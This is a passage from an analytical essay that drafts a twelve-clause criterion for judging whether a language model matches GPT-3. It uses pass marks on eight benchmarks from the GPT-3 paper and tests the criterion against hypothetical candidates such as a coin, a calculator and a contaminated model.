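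The same problem affects *pretraining priors d26 base*, a model from August 2026 with a CORE score of 0.2485. It misses the target by 0.008, about half the difference between the best and worst of Karpathy's seven runs. OpenAI's contest to train models that fit in 16 megabytes has a better rule. A new record must lower the loss by at least 0.005, and the entrant must submit enough runs to show at the 1% significance level that the improvement isn't luck.

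CORE's average can also hide a very bad result on one test. *Base model evaluation* (sampathchanda, 2025) reports a small nanochat model with a CORE score of 0.1976. Its corrected score on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, was −0.52, far worse than random guessing. Guessing on BoolQ would have raised its CORE score to about 0.221. A model with the same BoolQ score could still match GPT-2's CORE score by doing slightly better on the other 21 tests.

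The number also depends on the scoring code. According to a comment in a copy of that code on the site *Evaluation Scripts*, results roughly match the reference on every task except the reading test SQuAD. Anyone who uses 0.256525 as a threshold should therefore score models with nanochat's own code.

It is safer to build the criterion from the individual scores in the GPT-3 paper than from GPT-3's CORE score. Replacing GPT-2's CORE score with GPT-3's would be easier, and CFA UK's *Nanochat miniseries (Karpathy's discussion on GitHub)* (2026) mentions that Karpathy has published CORE scores for GPT-3. But nobody can now run GPT-3 on the 22 tests to check them.

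### Eight tests

Like nanochat's target, the criterion below corrects for chance and covers a wide range of tests, but it also adds a margin. It uses these eight tests from the GPT-3 paper. All numbers are percentages except CoQA's, which are F1 scores.

| Test | Task | GPT-3, few-shot | Guessing | Pass mark | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA | Last word of a passage | 86.4 | 0 | 81.4 | 43.2 |
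| TriviaQA | Trivia from memory | 71.2 | 0 | 66.2 | 35.6 |
| CoQA | Questions about a passage | 85.0 | 0 | 80.0 | 42.5 |
| RACE-h | High-school reading exam | 46.8 | 25 | 42.4 | 35.9 |
| ARC-Challenge | School science | 51.5 | 25 | 46.5 | 38.3 |
| WinoGrande | Ambiguous pronouns | 77.7 | 50 | 72.7 | 63.9 |
| Three-digit addition | Sums such as 481 + 307 | 80.2 | 0 | 75.2 | 40.1 |
| Symbol removal | Turning "s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n" into "succession" | 67.2 | 0 | 62.2 | 33.6 |

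The pass mark is GPT-3's score minus the margin. The floor is halfway between the score from guessing and GPT-3's score. Guessing scores about zero when a system has to write its own answer.

For the last two tests, unlike most, an evaluator can make new questions that are about as hard as the ones GPT-3 answered. Brown and colleagues drew the numbers for the sums at random from 0 to 999. For symbol removal, they took the 10,000 most common words of 5 to 14 letters and put a random punctuation mark or space between the letters. GPT-3's published scores should therefore apply to a new set made the same way, and no candidate can have memorised it. GPT-3 probably hadn't memorised the sums either, since Brown and colleagues searched its training data for 2,000 of them and found only 17.

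Symbol removal also comes closest to isolating what made GPT-3 notable, which was its ability to learn a task from examples in the prompt. GPT-3 scored 8.3% with only an instruction, 45.4% with one worked example and 67.2% with 100. That gain of 59 points is more than twice its gain on WebQuestions.

The specification omits two well-known tests, the Winograd schemas and PIQA, because GPT-3 may have seen parts of them in training. Brown and colleagues found 132 of the 273 Winograd schemas in the training data. On PIQA, which tests practical common sense, GPT-3 scored 3 points lower on the questions that didn't overlap with that data. LAMBADA also overlapped substantially, but GPT-3's score on the questions that didn't overlap was within half a point of its overall score, so LAMBADA can stay.

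### The criterion in full

1. Purpose: to decide whether a system of any design could replace GPT-3 for general work with English text. A stated purpose gives the judge something to go by when the wording is unclear.
2. Reference system: the GPT-3 model with 175 billion parameters, at the few-shot scores in the table. The criterion includes the numbers themselves because even the GPT-3 paper gives two for symbol removal, 67.2% in a table and 66.9% in the text.
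3. One system: the same unmodified system takes every test from text prompts, with no tools and no code or extra training for any one test. This excludes collections of narrow programs.
4. Test conditions: the system gives one answer to each of at least 1,000 randomly chosen questions per test, with a prompt fixed in advance and no more worked examples than GPT-3 had. It may answer multiple-choice questions either by ranking the options by probability or by writing its choice, because many chat models don't reveal probabilities.
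5. Benchmarks: the eight in the table, with OpenBookQA (pass mark 60.4%, floor 45.2%) and then WebQuestions (36.5% and 20.8%) as reserves if a test becomes unavailable. Naming the reserves now prevents arguments about substitutes later.
6. Baselines: a reserve replaces any test on which GPT-3's corrected score is below 0.2 when measured against the best simple program instead of guessing. Matching GPT-3 on such a test would show very little.
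7. Combining rule: the system reaches the pass mark on at least seven tests and the floor on the eighth, and a missing score counts as zero. This forgives one odd result but not a complete inability.
8. Margin: a fifth of GPT-3's lead over guessing, up to 5 points. Without the limit of 5 points, the margin on LAMBADA would be 17 points.
9. Cost cap: the whole run costs at most $1,000, or about 12 cents per question. This excludes systems that reach GPT-3's level only through enormous amounts of computation.
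10. Contamination: if anyone challenges a result, the judge picks two of the first six tests and gets 300 new questions in the style of each, and the candidate fails a test if its score falls over 10 points more than the average fall of two models with public training data. This catches memorised answers without requiring the developer's records.
11. Judge: a named person with no money on the outcome, or a named substitute, rules on clauses 3, 4, 6 and 10, and only the first registered run of each candidate counts. Registration stops a developer from entering seven copies of a model and keeping the luckiest.
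12. Fallback: volunteers have 60 days after the deadline to finish testing any system released before it, and the answer is "no" if they don't finish or the judge can't decide. Everyone then knows in advance how an incomplete test ends.

The dates aren't part of the criterion, so a question about a deadline or the price of training can add its own limits.

Clause 4 allows two scoring methods that aren't quite equal. Brown and colleagues usually ranked the options by average probability per token, but on ARC-Challenge and RACE they divided an option's probability after the question by its probability after the bare prompt "Answer:". Suppose "water" has a probability of 2% after the question and 1% after the bare prompt, while "limestone" has 0.4% and 0.05%. The ratios are 2 and 8, so "limestone" is scored as the answer even though "water" is more probable after the question. A chat model that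 writes its choice sees all the options together, which probably helps it a little. That seems acceptable, because disallowing written choices would exclude most of the best systems.

### Eight candidates

| Candidate | Basis for the verdict | Tests passed | Verdict | Deciding clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin | Reasoning | 0 | Fails | 7 |
| Large n-gram model | Reasoning | Probably 0 | Fails | 7 |
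| Calculator | Reasoning | 1 | Fails | 7 |
| Small model trained on the test questions | Reasoning from a similar case | 7 or 8, then 5 or 6 after a challenge | Fails | 10 |
| RoBERTa tuned for WinoGrande | One published score, then reasoning | 1 | Fails | 3 and 7 |
| GPT-3, run again | Published scores, then reasoning | 8 | Passes | 8 |
| Small nanochat model, October 2025 | Three published scores | At most 5 | Fails | 7 |
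| Current chat model without probabilities | Reasoning | 7 or 8 | Passes | 4 |

Guessing by coin flip should score about 50% on WinoGrande, 23 points below the pass mark. On 1,000 questions, that gap is 14 standard deviations. The n-gram model can't use the long context that LAMBADA and the reading tests require, and it recalls few facts. A calculator passes the addition test and fails everything else. A tree-search program for puzzles or games would do no better.

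The fourth candidate resembles the Llama 2 model that came within half a point of GPT-4 on MMLU after training on reworded questions. Its developer would train it on the questions from the first six tests and could also have it practise sums and symbol removal, which are easy to learn. It might pass all eight tests at first. After a challenge, it would probably fail the two tests the judge picks, so it would pass at most six.

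RoBERTa is a language model from before GPT-3. Brown and colleagues cite a score of 79% for a version tuned for WinoGrande, above GPT-3's 77.7%. That version is useless for trivia or arithmetic.

sampathchanda's results for the small nanochat model, converted from chance-corrected scores to ordinary percentages, are about 38% on LAMBADA, 34% on ARC-Challenge and 53% on WinoGrande. All three are well below even the floor, though the test conditions differed from GPT-3's. Bigger open-weight models have a much better chance of passing. Llama 2 7B, from 2023, would probably pass if it did beat GPT-3 "very slightly" across the board, as the creator of the "all benchmarks" market reported.

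For the chat model, the best evidence comes from the much older GPT-4, which scored far above the pass marks on ARC-Challenge and WinoGrande. The main risk is CoQA, which is scored by F1 and so penalises extra words. If the right answer is "white" and the model writes "Her cat was white", only one of the four words matches, and the answer scores 0.4 instead of 1. The worked examples in the prompt should teach the model to answer briefly.

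### Changing one clause at a time

| Change | Verdicts that flip |
|---|---|
| "At least one test" instead of clause 7 | Calculator, tuned RoBERTa and the model trained on the test questions now pass |
| No baseline rule | None |
| No margin | GPT-3 usually fails |
| Only ranking by probability | The chat model fails |
| No contamination rule | The model trained on the test questions passes |
| No cost cap | None |

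The first row assumes that the judge doesn't treat clause 3 as excluding RoBERTa for its extra training.

Without a margin, GPT-3 itself would probably fail the criterion. A new run uses different worked examples and new sums, so on each test GPT-3 is about as likely to score slightly below its published result as slightly above it. If the results were independent, it would match or beat at least seven of its eight published scores only 9 times in 256, or 3.5% of the time. The margin makes GPT-3 much less likely to fail by chance. On 1,000 new sums, for example, 5 points is more than three standard errors.

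Removing only the baseline rule changes no verdicts, because the other clauses still exclude the trivial systems. But it would let an author choose worse tests. GPT-3 did no better than chance on WiC and scored 0.44% on a test of reading words spelled backwards. With a flat 5-point margin, coin flips would almost certainly match GPT-3 on WiC, and a program that prints nothing would match it on reversed words. Neither would come close to matching GPT-3 on seven tests, but both would pass a criterion that has no baseline rule and requires only "some" of the tests.

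The cost cap doesn't change any verdict in the table either. It matters only for very expensive systems, such as the o3 preview, so most authors could leave it out.

Clause 3 turned out to be more important than the table suggests. Suppose someone puts a router in front of the best specialised programs of 2020, using the scores that Brown and colleagues list for comparison:

- On CoQA, RACE-h, ARC-Challenge and WinoGrande, tuned models scored 90.7, 90.0, 78.5 and 84.6, far above the pass marks.
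- On TriviaQA, a system that looked up answers in 21 million documents scored 68.0%, against a pass mark of 66.2%.
- A calculator and a short program that deletes symbols pass the last two tests.

That makes seven. The best earlier system on LAMBADA scored 68.0%, below the pass mark but above the floor. The bundle would meet the combining rule even though no single program in it could do a quarter of the tasks. Clause 3 excludes the bundle both because it isn't one unmodified system and because one of its parts looks things up. If a system is closed, the judge can check whether it is a bundle by asking questions that mix skills.

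### What it still gets wrong

A model can meet this criterion even if it scores four points below GPT-3 on every test, which would make it clearly worse than GPT-3. To exclude such a model, an author can also require the average shortfall to be at most two points. A model at GPT-3's true level would rarely fail this requirement, because chance differences in scores mostly cancel out over eight tests.

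This specification doesn't test long pieces of writing, a large part of what people admired in GPT-3, so a candidate with good exam results and dull prose will pass. Brown and colleagues asked about 80 people per model to tell short machine-written news articles from real ones. Participants were right 52% of the time for GPT-3, barely better than guessing, and 86% of the time for a deliberately bad model. Adding this test would take many volunteers and wouldn't separate similar models well, since participants were right only 55% of the time for the 13-billion-parameter version.

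All eight tests are in English, so a model that is excellent in Chinese but mediocre in English fails. Clause 1 mentions English for this reason.

Small models that reason well but store few facts are harder to classify. HRM-Text, with 1 billion parameters, beat GPT-3 by 30 points on ARC-Challenge and by 46 on DROP. But its 72.4% on WinoGrande is 0.3 points short of the pass mark, and a model that small probably can't store enough facts to reach 66.2% on TriviaQA. If so, it would fail two tests and fall short of GPT-3 level. That seems right under clause 1, because someone who used GPT-3 to answer factual questions couldn't switch to HRM-Text. Some people would still call it a mistake, and an author who cares mainly about reasoning should replace TriviaQA.

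### A checklist

- Would the reference system pass if someone ran it again?
- Would a coin, an empty reply and a calculator all fail?
- Does the text include every threshold as a number?
- Can someone score a system that returns only text?
- What happens if one score is missing, or all of them?
- Could a bundle of specialised programs pass?
- Who decides if the judge disappears?
- Which verdicts change if you delete each clause in turn?

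### A version for a casual bet

Two friends with $20 at stake don't need twelve clauses. They could write:

"By 31 December 2027, one language model without tools will score at least 66% on TriviaQA, 81% on LAMBADA and 72% on WinoGrande, with one try per question and as many worked examples as GPT-3 had. The model must not have had special training for these tests. Sam decides the answer, which is no if any score is missing."

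The three numbers are the pass marks from the table, rounded down. Flipping a coin, using a calculator or running an n-gram model would fail the test, and GPT-3 would almost certainly pass. A model that had memorised the test questions could also pass if Sam didn't notice the memorisation.
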